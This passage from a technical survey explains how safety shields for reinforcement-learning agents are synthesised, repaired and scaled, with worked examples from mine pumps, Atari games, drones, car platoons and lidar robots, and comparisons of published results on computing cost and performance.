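The start conditions apply at the first step and the step conditions at every step. F *φ* means *φ* holds now or at some later time, so GF *φ* means *φ* keeps happening, however long the system runs. The assumptions and the guarantees can each include several GF conditions. The guarantees must hold only if the assumptions do. Synthesis from GR(1) takes polynomial time, whereas for full LTL the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

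The GF conditions express liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Liveness matters because safety rules can block the task. For example, a pump in a mine has to remove water but must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. If the methane never clears, the pump can never run and the mine stays flooded. A specification that also requires high water to go down eventually is therefore impossible to satisfy, and the synthesis tool reports this before anyone deploys the shield. Georgescu and colleagues solve the problem by adding the assumption that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row, long enough to pump the water down.

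The shield keeps a liveness goal achievable but does not force the agent to pursue it. A monitor cannot prove that a liveness assumption has failed, because the methane might still clear later. It can only warn that the methane has not cleared for a long time.

When the monitor observes a violation of a step assumption, the repair has four stages:

1. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed event.
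2. The synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If it cannot, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment would force a failure, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
4. The tool computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

The repaired specification is always achievable from the current state, partly because the repair can relax the rules. When it does, "safe" means safe under the weaker rules, so the engineer should decide in advance which rules the repair may weaken.

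### The mine pump and the submarine

In the first test, which used the mine, the original specification required the pump to run after high water and stay off after methane, and assumed that the two never occur together. In deployment they sometimes did, which made the rules contradictory. The repair dropped the assumption and relaxed the pumping rule, so that the pump had to run only when there was high water and no methane. It kept the methane rule because an explosion is worse than a flood.

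The table shows deployment results after 200,000 training steps, with ten seeds for each learning agent. Success means following the repaired rules, and rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| DQN, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN, original shield, switched off when the rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
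| DQN, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

Obeying the rules reduced the adaptive agent's earnings by a net 93 compared with the unshielded agent, but it still earned about 250 more than the fixed controller that followed the same rules. The shield let the agent choose when to pump if neither rule applied, so it could save money by pumping when electricity was cheap. CPO and Lagrangian PPO followed the rules during training but broke them in conditions that training had not included.

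The second test used Seaquest, with a specification that assumed the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In deployment, it used two per step once the supply fell to 48 units. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps. Under the original assumption, the shield could let it stay at the bottom until 24 units of oxygen were left. At the faster rate, 24 units last 12 steps, so the submarine runs out of oxygen at a depth of 44.

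The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to keep rescuing divers at two of the depths. Over five seeds, it prevented every oxygen failure in deployment, while the original shield failed in every episode. The adaptive agent had an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for an agent that had the repaired shield from the start, but the standard errors of 20 and 14 are too large to establish a difference. CPO and Lagrangian PPO also avoided running out of oxygen, but earned rewards of only 20 and 22.

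The test was also favourable in one respect, because the change came early enough for a repair to work. For a submarine at the maximum depth, 48 units are just enough to surface at the faster rate, so if the change had come at 40 units, it could not have reached the surface under any shield. A repair starts only after the assumption has failed, so it can protect the agent only if the old shield has left enough margin.

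### What updates do to convergence

The argument that a convergent algorithm still converges behind a shield holds only if the shield is fixed. Each update to the shield changes which actions are available or what happens when the agent proposes them, so the agent faces a new MDP with estimates it learned in the old one. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' five environments, reward fell temporarily after updates. The sharpest drop came at the first update, when the shield changed most.

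If the updates stop, the argument applies again from the last update onwards, provided that the algorithm still explores enough and its learning rate has not become too small. If the updates never stop, convergence of the estimated probabilities is not enough, because an action whose true risk is exactly at the threshold can keep switching between allowed and blocked as its estimated risk moves slightly above and below the threshold.

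Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting the data first and keeping the shield fixed while the agent learns. An engineer who needs adaptive updates can get a similar result by freezing the shield near the end and training further before measuring the final reward. The frozen shield may still block good routes on which the agent collected too little data.

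## Why shield computation outgrows small models

An accurate model is useful only if the shield's computation finishes. The backward search for dangerous states takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game graph, and that graph grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. This is why Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe shield computation as exponential.

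Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They enlarged the map of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 cells. The number of cells grew by a factor of 100, and the average computing time rose by about the same factor, from 0.15 to 15.4 seconds. In a highway simulation, they added variables instead. The next table gives the number of entries in the finished shield.

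| Highway | Fixed speed | Adjustable speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 358 | 3,553 |
| Three lanes | 8,355 | 232,216 |

Adding the third lane multiplied the size by 23 when the speed was fixed and by 65 when it was adjustable. Computing time rose from 0.1 seconds for the smallest shield to 50 seconds for the largest.

### Counting the states

Suppose several drones share a grid of 15 × 9 = 135 cells, and the shield must keep one of them from colliding with the others. A state must record where every drone is, so each additional drone multiplies the number of states by 135. The table assumes that the drones move one after another, each with four possible moves, and that a computer checks ten million transitions a second.

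| Other drones | Joint positions | Transitions | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135² = 18,225 | 146,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 135⁴ = 332 million | 5.3 billion | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 135⁶ = 6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 168 days |

If all the drones could move at once, the last row would have 2.5 × 10¹⁶ transitions and the search would take 79 years. The shield for six drones would also take 3 terabytes to store, with one bit for each of the four actions in each state.

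No algorithm can avoid this growth in every case, because deciding who wins a safety game from a compact description, such as a short program, is EXPTIME-complete. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. This is a worst-case bound, so particular games can still be easy.

Continuous variables have the same effect once the engineer divides them into cells. At 100 cells per variable, the pendulum in the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, which has two state variables, needs 10⁴ cells. Their quadrotor has six variables and needs 10¹² cells. A drone that moves and turns freely in three dimensions has 12 and needs 10²⁴.

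Larger cells mean fewer of them, but they make the shield more cautious. Suppose a drone drifts forward by 0.3 metres per step and the cells are 1 metre wide. The model does not record the drone's position within a cell, so at each step it must allow both staying in the cell and entering the next one. After ten steps the real drone has moved 3 metres, but the model allows anything from 0 to 10. The shield may stop the drone from approaching a wall it could not yet reach. With cells of 0.1 metres, each step covers exactly three cells and the error disappears. But this requires ten times as many cells along each dimension, so a six-dimensional model needs a million times as many in total.

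A shield learned from data may still need a grid. Hashimoto and colleagues' method for continuous states stores its safe set on a lattice of points and rounds each state to one of them. They tested it on MountainCar, which has only two state variables.

### Rules with memory

The safety specification also adds states, because the game combines the specification's automaton with the abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that for a rule such as "never enter a building", the automaton needs only one state besides the error state. Rules about timing can need many more.

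Suppose the drone must answer radio requests within 20 steps, and one answer settles all open requests. The automaton only has to track the age of the oldest open request, which takes about 20 states. If each answer must come exactly 20 steps after its request, the automaton has to record which of the last 20 steps had a request, which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) states. Multiplying that by the 18,225 joint positions of two drones gives a game with 19 billion states.

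In the worst case, the automaton grows doubly exponentially. Suppose the drone hears the codes of closed landing pads during its flight and must not land on any of them. If the codes have *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ pads, and the automaton must distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of closed pads. Five-bit codes give 32 pads and 4.3 billion sets. An LTL formula can express this rule by comparing codes bit by bit, and its length grows only with the square of *n*. Most rules in shielding experiments are much simpler, so the number of objects and physical variables usually affects computation more than the formula does.

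The shield's memory can also slow learning if the agent has to observe it. Under the first radio rule, an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each situation would have 20 times as many estimates to learn.

### What researchers have computed

The next table lists results reported from 2017 to 2026. The state counts for the cars are calculations based on speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres.

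| Source | Year | Task | Size | Synthesis time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | 2017 | Water tank | 602 states | Under 1 second | Not reported |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | 2017 | 15 × 9 grid, one opponent | At most 18,225 joint positions | 0.6 seconds | Not reported |
| Jansen and colleagues | 2018 | Pac-Man, 9 × 7, one ghost | 5,912 separate calculations | 10 minutes | Computer with 16 GB |
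| Jansen and colleagues | 2018 | Pac-Man, 27 × 25, four ghosts | 269,426 separate calculations | 5.5 hours | Computer with 16 GB |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 2024 | Two cars, gap under 200 m | About 51,000 states | 6.5 seconds | Not reported |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 2024 | Three cars, gaps under 50 m | About 10 million states | 78 minutes | Not reported |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 2024 | Three cars, gaps under 200 m | About 160 million states | Stopped after 12 hours | Not reported |
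| Heck and colleagues | 2026 | Drone delivery, 21 × 15 | About 87,000 states | Under 1 second for the basic risks | Under 500 MB extra |
| Rieder and colleagues | 2026 | Highway, three lanes | 232,216 table entries | 50 seconds | Laptop with 32 GB |

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling stopped the computation when it was less than 3 per cent complete. At a constant rate, it would have taken more than 16 days, over 300 times as long as the version with shorter gaps, for a model with only 16 times as many states. Linear time in theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a given program runs in linear time.

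Könighofer and colleagues state in their 2025 review that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, which seems to conflict with these sizes. The review cites a version of the Pac-Man work by Jansen and colleagues in support. Their safety model for the classic maze has about 10¹² states, but Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and calculated the risks separately for each decision, using many models of roughly a million states each. Storing a single 8-byte risk for every state of the full model would have taken 8 terabytes.

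This worked because each calculation took about 0.07 to 0.18 seconds in all four mazes, so the total time depended mainly on the number of calculations. The review's figure is therefore correct for shields that look a limited number of steps ahead in an environment that can be split up, but it does not show that an engineer can solve a game with billions of states for an unlimited horizon.

Developers of shielding tools also name obstacles other than model size. Pranger and Könighofer consider the main one the lack of accessible software that connects shield synthesis to standard RL libraries. In the July 2026 lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer called an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding and discussed recent progress in learning such models. When a model takes seconds to solve, most of the work may well be writing it and connecting it to the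 agent. Computing time becomes the limit when the model includes more moving objects or physical variables.

### Keeping only what matters for safety

Proponents of shielding reply that a shield doesn't have to model the whole environment. Alshiekh and colleagues argued in 2017 that the computation needed depends only on the specification and a very abstract model, however complex the rest of the system is. According to the 2025 review, the model can leave out air temperature and the location of the drone's target, for example, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building.

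This argument works most clearly in Pac-Man. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states because each state records which dots the agent has eaten. Each dot doubles the number of states, so removing about 126 dots reduces the total to about 10¹². Jansen and colleagues could leave the dots out without making the shield less accurate because the dots determine the score but do not affect how the ghosts move in the model.

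To find which variables are safe to leave out, an engineer first lists the variables that the safety rule mentions, then adds every variable that influences how the listed ones change. The engineer repeats the second step until there is nothing left to add. Any variable not on the list can safely be left out.

The delivery drone's safety rule involves its position. Position depends on speed and wind, and speed depends on how hard the drone can brake, which depends on the weight of the package. The address on the package affects none of these, so the model can leave it out. If the drone must also avoid other aircraft, the model has to include their positions and speeds.

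Leaving variables out of the shield's model works best for information that matters only to the task, such as scores, addresses and lists of completed deliveries. It helps much less when the danger comes from many moving objects or complicated physics. Even without the dots, Pac-Man still had 10¹² states, so Jansen and colleagues needed the other shortcuts. A small change to the game can also make an irrelevant variable relevant to safety. In the original arcade game, eating one of the four large dots makes the ghosts harmless for a while. A shield that took account of this would have to record how long the effect will last and which of the four dots are left. Recording the dots alone multiplies the number of states by 16.

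An engineer can leave a variable that affects safety out of the model by assuming its worst value everywhere. The shield remains safe but blocks more actions. Suppose a heavy package doubles a drone's stopping distance from 4 metres to 8. A model that leaves out the package has half as many states, but the shield then makes an empty drone slow down 4 metres too early. Whether this reduces the return depends on how often the drone flies empty near obstacles.

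### States the shield cannot see

So far, the shield has had access to the current state. If it cannot observe the second drone, it must track the set of cells where that drone might be. A grid of 135 cells has 2¹³⁵, or about 4 × 10⁴⁰, possible sets. Many of them never occur in practice, but the number that do can still be exponentially larger than the number of positions.

Incomplete information also reduces the number of actions a shield can guarantee are safe. Suppose the hidden drone is behind either the left or the right corner. One of the two turns is safe, but the shield can't tell which, so it must block both if its guarantee is absolute.

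Probabilities make the problem harder still. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for partially observable MDPs is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A shield can avoid this difficulty by allowing only some of the safe actions. It remains correct, but the extra blocking may lower the return.

A shield's guarantee also assumes that the labels it reads, such as "building ahead", are correct. In Seaquest the simulator supplied these labels, but a real drone would need a vision system to produce them. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked as collisions but cannot ensure that the vision system recognises an object.

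If each image independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled wrongly, 18 per cent of flights with 200 images will have at least one wrong label. Many of these errors will be harmless, because the agent was not about to do anything dangerous. But missing a building is dangerous if the agent is flying towards it, and the shield's proof does not cover that case.

An engineer can include sensor errors in the model, but this makes the shield more cautious. If the measured position may be wrong by one cell in any direction, including diagonally, the drone could be in any of nine cells. Unless earlier measurements rule some of them out, the shield must block every move that is unsafe from at least one of those cells.

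### Separate shields for several agents

When one shield controls several agents, the number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the car platoon studied by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, each car chooses among three accelerations, so nine controlled cars have 3⁹ = 19,683 joint choices. A central shield also needs the state of every car, so the cars must communicate constantly.

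Giving each car its own shield avoids both problems. The shield for one car needs only three variables: that car's speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them. It took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the researchers used copies of it for a platoon of ten cars. Counted as in the table, a central shield for that platoon would involve about 6 × 10³² states.

But separate shields may not exist, even if a central one does. A car in the middle of the platoon cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a halt, after which the damaged car can no longer control its distance from the car in front. The middle car therefore cannot guarantee its own safety, even if it can observe the gap behind. The solution is to let each car assume that the shield of the car behind will prevent a rear-end collision.

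Separate shields can also block safe actions. Suppose two drones want to use a gap wide enough for only one, and neither can detect the other. If each shield allows entry because the other drone might stay out, both drones may enter and collide. Unless the shields are coordinated in advance, both must therefore keep their drones out, although one could pass safely. A central shield would let the drones through one at a time, so the excess blocking is due entirely to each separate shield's limited information.

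Könighofer and colleagues note that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems in general. The platoon is easier to verify because the cars form a line and each follows a simple rule.

### When no shield exists

A search can also finish quickly and find that the starting state is already dangerous. No shield then exists for that combination of specification and model, so more computing time cannot help. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often happens in continuous environments because the specification is inconsistent.

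They help the engineer find the cause by writing out the rules for a limited number of steps and searching for a way to force a violation. Some explanations are unconditional, meaning a fixed sequence of events defeats every possible response. In the mine example, high water and methane at the same time defeated every response under the original rules.

Other explanations are conditional, because the events depend on what the agent does. In the tank example with the 50-second valve rule, the environment floods the tank if the valve opens and drains it if the valve stays closed. The remedy is a different rule if these events can really happen, and a better model if they can't. For example, if the household always draws some water within 50 seconds of the tank starting to fill, the engineer can add this fact to the model and run the search again.

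If the events are realistic, the engineer has to weaken the specification. Krasowski and colleagues describe two common ways, called legal safety and passive safety. Neither counts unavoidable accidents caused by others as failures of the agent. Under passive safety, a robot may only need to be standing still whenever a collision occurs. Returns measured with such a shield are not directly comparable with those measured under the original specification, because the weaker one may permit faster routes and more collisions.

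A probabilistic shield can hide the fact that a specification is impossible to meet, because the software can still produce a shield by falling back on the least risky action, as it usually does. Rieder and colleagues call a state "dangerous" if no action in it meets the threshold. Before training, an engineer should check whether the starting state is dangerous and how often the agent is likely to reach other dangerous states. If the agent spends most of its time in such states, the fallback rule determines its behaviour, not the threshold.

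## Ways to shield larger systems and what each gives up

When a safety game is too large to solve, an engineer can solve a smaller game instead or postpone most of the work until the agent is running. Most of these shortcuts have drawbacks. Some weaken the guarantee or block safe actions, and if the work is postponed, the agent may have to wait for its shield.

### Fewer variables and better coordinates

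Leaving out variables that cannot affect safety, like the dots in Pac-Man, makes the game smaller without any loss. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) does this for cart-pole, a standard test in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The state has four variables: the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and speed. The safety rule limits only the angle. In the equations of motion, the pole's movement depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. The shield therefore needs only the pole's two variables. Dividing each variable into 30 intervals gives a grid of 30² = 900 cells instead of 30⁴ = 810,000. The learner is left to keep the cart near its starting point, which is also part of the task.

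They also save cells by changing coordinates before dividing the state space into a grid. In one task, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing by occasionally hitting it downwards. The obvious variables are the ball's height p and velocity v, but both change constantly, so the ball crosses many cells between bounces. Each crossing adds to the rounding error. The ball's mechanical energy does not change in free fall:

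E = mgp + ½mv²

A 1-kilogram ball at rest 5 metres up has about 49 joules of energy. After falling to 3 metres, it moves at 6.3 metres per second and still has 49 joules. On a grid of energy and velocity, the ball stays in the same energy row until it hits the ground or the agent hits it, so the cells can be much larger and still be precise enough.

In another task, a satellite circles a central obstacle, avoids smaller ones and collects rewards at random destinations. The researchers replaced its two position coordinates with an angle and a distance from the centre. For cart-pole, they knew of no quantity that stays constant, so they computed a rough shield for three steps and fitted a curve to its boundaries. The table compares the shields before and after the change. Higher scores are better for the satellite task, and lower scores are better for the other two.

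| Task | Cells | Computing time | Score with original shield | Score with new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 → 10 seconds | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 → 650 | 19 minutes → 1.3 seconds | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Cart-pole | 900 → 400 | 0.5 → 0.2 seconds | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite scored 1.12 without a shield, so the original shield lowered its score and the new one raised it. The original grid wrongly marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, which suggests blocking safe actions caused much of the loss. But each score seems to come from a single trained controller, so chance may also have contributed.

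The method depends on finding suitable coordinates. When the researchers described the ball by its energy and height instead of its energy and velocity, every cell became unsafe, because a ball with a given energy and height could be either rising or falling. The short computing times also depend on testing sample points in each cell instead of proving where every point goes, so the shield can miss a dangerous point between samples. On the ball's original grid, a method that covers every point took 41 hours instead of 19 minutes.

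### Looking only at the near future

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield while the agent is running, and only for states it may soon reach. They tested the idea on a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors, collects apples and tries not to collide. A snake can change direction only at crossings, so the software uses the time it spends in a corridor to prepare for the next one:

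1. It lists the positions the opponent could have reached by the time the snake arrives.
2. From each of these, it builds a small MDP covering the next *h* steps.
3. It calculates the lowest collision risk the snake can achieve after taking each exit.
4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

If the opponent chooses a corridor in the meantime, the software can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities.

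The researchers timed 200 calculations for each horizon. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes. The ten-step Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues took hours to compute before training. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 cells barely changed the time, although it greatly increases the number of possible game positions. The time now grows exponentially with the horizon instead of with the size of the game.

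The guarantee is weaker because it covers only the next *h* steps. The computing time also has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait, which a hovering drone can do but a plane cannot. At half a second each, 100,000 decisions take about 14 hours, so over a long training run the repeated calculations may take longer than computing the whole shield in advance.

Judging by the Snake results, removing the shield after training is not a good way to avoid the delay. The next table shows how many of 1,000 games the agents won after 270,000 training steps with deep Q-learning. An "informed" agent also received a penalty for every action the shield blocked. The percentages are risk thresholds.

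| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent that had trained without a shield won most often.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) applied a similar look-ahead to agents already trained to play Atari games. The shield looked five frames ahead by trying out moves in the game's emulator, so it needed no separate abstract model. For dangers that an agent can avoid at such short notice, two kinds of agent satisfied each safety rule in all 30 recorded runs, without further training.

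This method also takes exponentially longer as the horizon grows. An Atari controller offers up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18⁵ = 1.9 million sequences of five actions and 34 million of six. One rule in the game Bowling would require looking hundreds of frames ahead, far more than this method can search.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) reduces this work by giving up exactness. It replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game, DreamerV2, and simulates possible futures in it. Another network estimates the danger beyond the end of each simulation. If the check predicts a violation, a backup policy trained to avoid danger takes over. The paper gives probabilistic bounds on the check's accuracy, but errors in the learned model limit how reliable the shield can be.

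### A separate shield for each rule

An engineer can keep a guarantee that has no time limit by splitting the specification into several rules, computing a full shield for each and then combining the shields. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, allowing only the actions that every shield allows. The combination needs a repair step because two correct shields may together leave the agent with no allowed action.

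A fixed-wing drone, for example, cannot hover, so it must always fly on to another position. An engineer might compute one shield for avoiding a crane and another for avoiding a radio mast, with each shield accounting for only its own obstacle.

| Position | Possible moves | Crane shield allows | Mast shield allows | Both allow | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Ahead to the junction | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead |
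| Junction | Left to the park, ahead to the alley | Left, ahead | Left, ahead | Left, ahead | Left |
| Alley | Ahead to the fork | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead | Position removed |
| Fork | Left into the crane, right into the mast | Right | Left | Nothing | Position removed |

At the fork, the crane shield allows only the move that hits the mast, and the mast shield allows only the move that hits the crane. The intersection of the two shields is therefore empty there. If the engineer used it unchanged, the drone could enter the alley and then have no permitted move at the fork.

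The repair is the usual backward search, limited to the moves that both shields allow. It removes the fork, which has no moves left, and then the alley, whose only move leads to the fork. The junction loses the move ahead but keeps the move to the left, so the search stops. The repaired shield lets the drone circle between the park and the junction.

If the drone could also climb at the fork and return to the park, both shields would allow the climb. The intersection at the fork would then contain one move, so the repair would remove nothing and the alley would remain open.

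Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prove that the repaired intersection is the least restrictive shield for the combined rules, provided that each separate shield is the least restrictive for its own rule. Any shield that enforces both rules also enforces each one, so it can allow only moves that both separate shields allow. Combining the shields is also faster than computing a new one from scratch, because the search can ignore moves that either shield already blocks.

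This speed is useful when some rules become known only during operation. In the paper's experiments, a simulated robot drives through an unknown area and sees only nearby obstacles. The coarsest version of the software divides the visible square into 20 × 20 = 400 cells and computes one shield for avoiding each cell. When the robot detects obstacles, the software combines the shields for the cells they occupy. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations.

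Preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 minutes with the finest. Combining the shields then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. That is still slow for a robot that takes a step every 0.1 seconds, even though its model has only three state variables.

Because obstacles may lie beyond the robot's view, the shield treats the edge of the visible square as a wall, and the robot must always be able to stay inside it. If newly visible obstacles leave the new shield without a safe action, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one works. This is safe as long as the obstacles do not move, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

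### A separate shield for each agent

In the car platoon, each shield controls a different car, so the allowed actions cannot conflict as they did at the fork. If every shield allows its car at least one acceleration, the cars can carry out any combination of allowed accelerations. But each shield's guarantee still depends on the assumption that the car behind will not cause a collision.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling ensure that such assumptions are sound by putting the agents in order and letting each shield rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. In the platoon, the order starts with the car at the back, whose shield needs no assumption. The fixed order rules out circular reasoning, where, for example, two drones' shields each allow their drone to enter a gap on the assumption that the other drone will give way.

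The safety guarantee remains absolute. For three cars with gaps under 50 metres, computing the separate shield took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for a central one.

The engineer has to find suitable guarantees by hand, and these may be stricter than the original specification. In a second example from the paper, ten connected chemical production units must not overflow, and the two that supply consumers must not run empty. One of these two cannot meet demand with its outside supplier alone, so its shield has to assume that other units will not run empty either. The researchers therefore required all ten units never to run empty. This blocks some behaviour that the original specification allowed, but the shields took less than a second to compute.

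Performance improved in both examples. The cars had to follow each other closely, and the researchers trained them one after another, each with its own shield. Their average gap, calculated from the reported costs, was about 29 metres. A single shielded learner that controlled all the cars did little better than random driving, which left gaps of about 80 metres. The best unshielded agents, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, kept gaps of at most 19 metres but risked crashing. At the chemical plant, the separately trained and shielded agents had the lowest cost, 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded agents.

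These examples suit the method because the influence between agents runs mainly in one direction. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fully separate permissions often rule out the best team behaviour when that behaviour is safe only if the agents coordinate. A simple case is two drones that could take turns in a narrow gap. The paper aims to recover the best safe team behaviour without a central controller at run time.

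*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* starts with a central shield and splits it into separate shields that need no communication. Agents with the separate shields performed about as well as agents with the central one. But the engineer must still compute the central shield first, so the method doesn't reduce the size of the game.

Splitting also helps when agents can observe only part of the state. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu model the safety requirements in parts in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*. Their agents remained safe in environments about 100 times larger than those of other leading model-based methods. If size means the number of states, however, adding just one drone to a grid of 135 cells multiplies it by about 135, which is more than that gain.

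### Continuous states and actions without a grid

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) writes the safety rules as conditions on real numbers, so the shield doesn't need a grid for the robot's motion. Suppose a robot on a line moves from position x to x + a at each step and must never go below zero. At x = 0.4, the shield allows any a of at least −0.4. If the agent proposes −1, a solver finds the closest safe action, −0.4.

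With many such rules, some situations may have no action that satisfies them all. Before deployment, the software therefore checks whether a safe action exists for every possible observation. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute because it can miss these situations. With one version of the rules, the robot never ran out of safe actions in 500 test episodes, but the check proved that it could.

The main test used a robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The next table compares a fully trained agent with and without its lidar readings. Each cell shows the share of runs that reached the target, then the share that ended in a collision.

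| Shield | Normal agent | Agent without lidar readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87%, 3% | 22%, 78% |
| Collision rule | 87%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90%, 0% | 47%, 1% |
| Both rules, closest safe action | 92%, 0% | 69%, 1% |

With only the collision rule, many of the second agent's crashes became runs in which it moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rule, which forbids repeating recent actions in the same place, blocks some harmless actions but raised the success rate by forcing the robot to try something else. Replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one also worked much better than choosing an arbitrary safe one. The remaining collisions happened because the lidar beams did not cover every direction, so the shield missed some obstacles.

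The method requires exact equations for the robot's motion. Its guarantee does not limit how long the solver can take, and Kim and colleagues list the time needed to find a safe action as an open problem.

*ShardNet* (2026) instead builds the restrictions into the neural network, so that every action it produces satisfies them, even during training. The safe actions can form several separate ranges. For example, a drone in front of a tower may be able to turn sharply left or right but not fly straight on. The network still needs a correct description of the safe set, so someone has to derive it or verify a learned one.

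### Switching the shield on only where it may be needed

A shield that is quick to compute may still slow the agent down. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, synthesised a shield for a simple two-dimensional navigation task in under 3 seconds. Consulting it at every step made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of its actions.

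One way to reduce the delay a shield adds is to find the inputs for which the trained network never needs correction. Software divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe. A verification program then tries to prove that the network chooses a safe action for every input in those regions. During operation, the shield runs only in the regions without a proof.

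For the five agents tested, the shield was active on 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and decisions took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield, down from 31 to 40 times. The guarantee remains absolute. The agent's return should not change either, because the shield is off only where it would not have intervened.

Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors. The proof applies to one fixed network and any further training would invalidate it, so the method saves time only in deployment. In a second task, with a lidar robot, the researchers skipped the formal proof to save time and relied on the samples. The slowdown fell from about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6, but the guarantee was only probabilistic.

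Testing alone would not have shown that these agents needed a shield. All five agents for the first task completed 100 random trials without a collision, but the verification program found unsafe inputs for each.

### Checking a fallback plan at run time

Model predictive shielding tests a fallback plan, such as braking, for each proposed action, so it doesn't need to compute the set of safe states. However, a poor fallback plan can make the shield block more actions than necessary and make the agent too cautious.

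The computation needed for each check depends on the length of the plan and the speed of the simulator, not on the number of possible states. Dividing each of the 72 observations of the simulated car in Safety Gymnasium into 100 intervals would produce a grid of 10¹⁴⁴ cells, but each check had to simulate at most 100 steps.

With an exact simulator and no randomness, the guarantee is absolute, because the agent always has a tested plan to fall back on. Randomness makes the check take more computation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan fails at most 1 per cent of the time, the software would need to run 299 random simulations without a failure for every proposal. Li and Bastani adapted the method to random disturbances in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019).

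### General AI systems behind a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for general AI systems. A world model would predict the effects of the system's outputs, a specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would have to prove that an output meets the specification before anyone relied on it. The paper is a research agenda, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on it in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The proposal would require far more than the shields in this section, which protect robots, vehicles and games. The hardest requirement to meet is probably the world model, and a faster verifier would not make it easier to build. Only a few variables affect whether a drone collides with something. For a rule such as "the system's advice must not cause serious injury",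 the model would also have to cover what people believe and how they react, and no one has a reliable model of that. An engineer could choose a narrower rule, such as "never transfer money without approval", but the model would still have to cover every way in which the system might break it.

### Choosing a method

Engineers can combine many of these methods. Leaving out irrelevant variables is always a sensible first step, because it reduces the work for whichever method follows. The table lists the largest or clearest demonstration of each method from the examples above.

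| Method | When most of the work happens | Guarantee | Added blocking or delay | Demonstration | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out irrelevant variables | Before training | Unchanged | None | Pac-Man, from 10⁵⁰ to 10¹² states | Many variables affect only the task |
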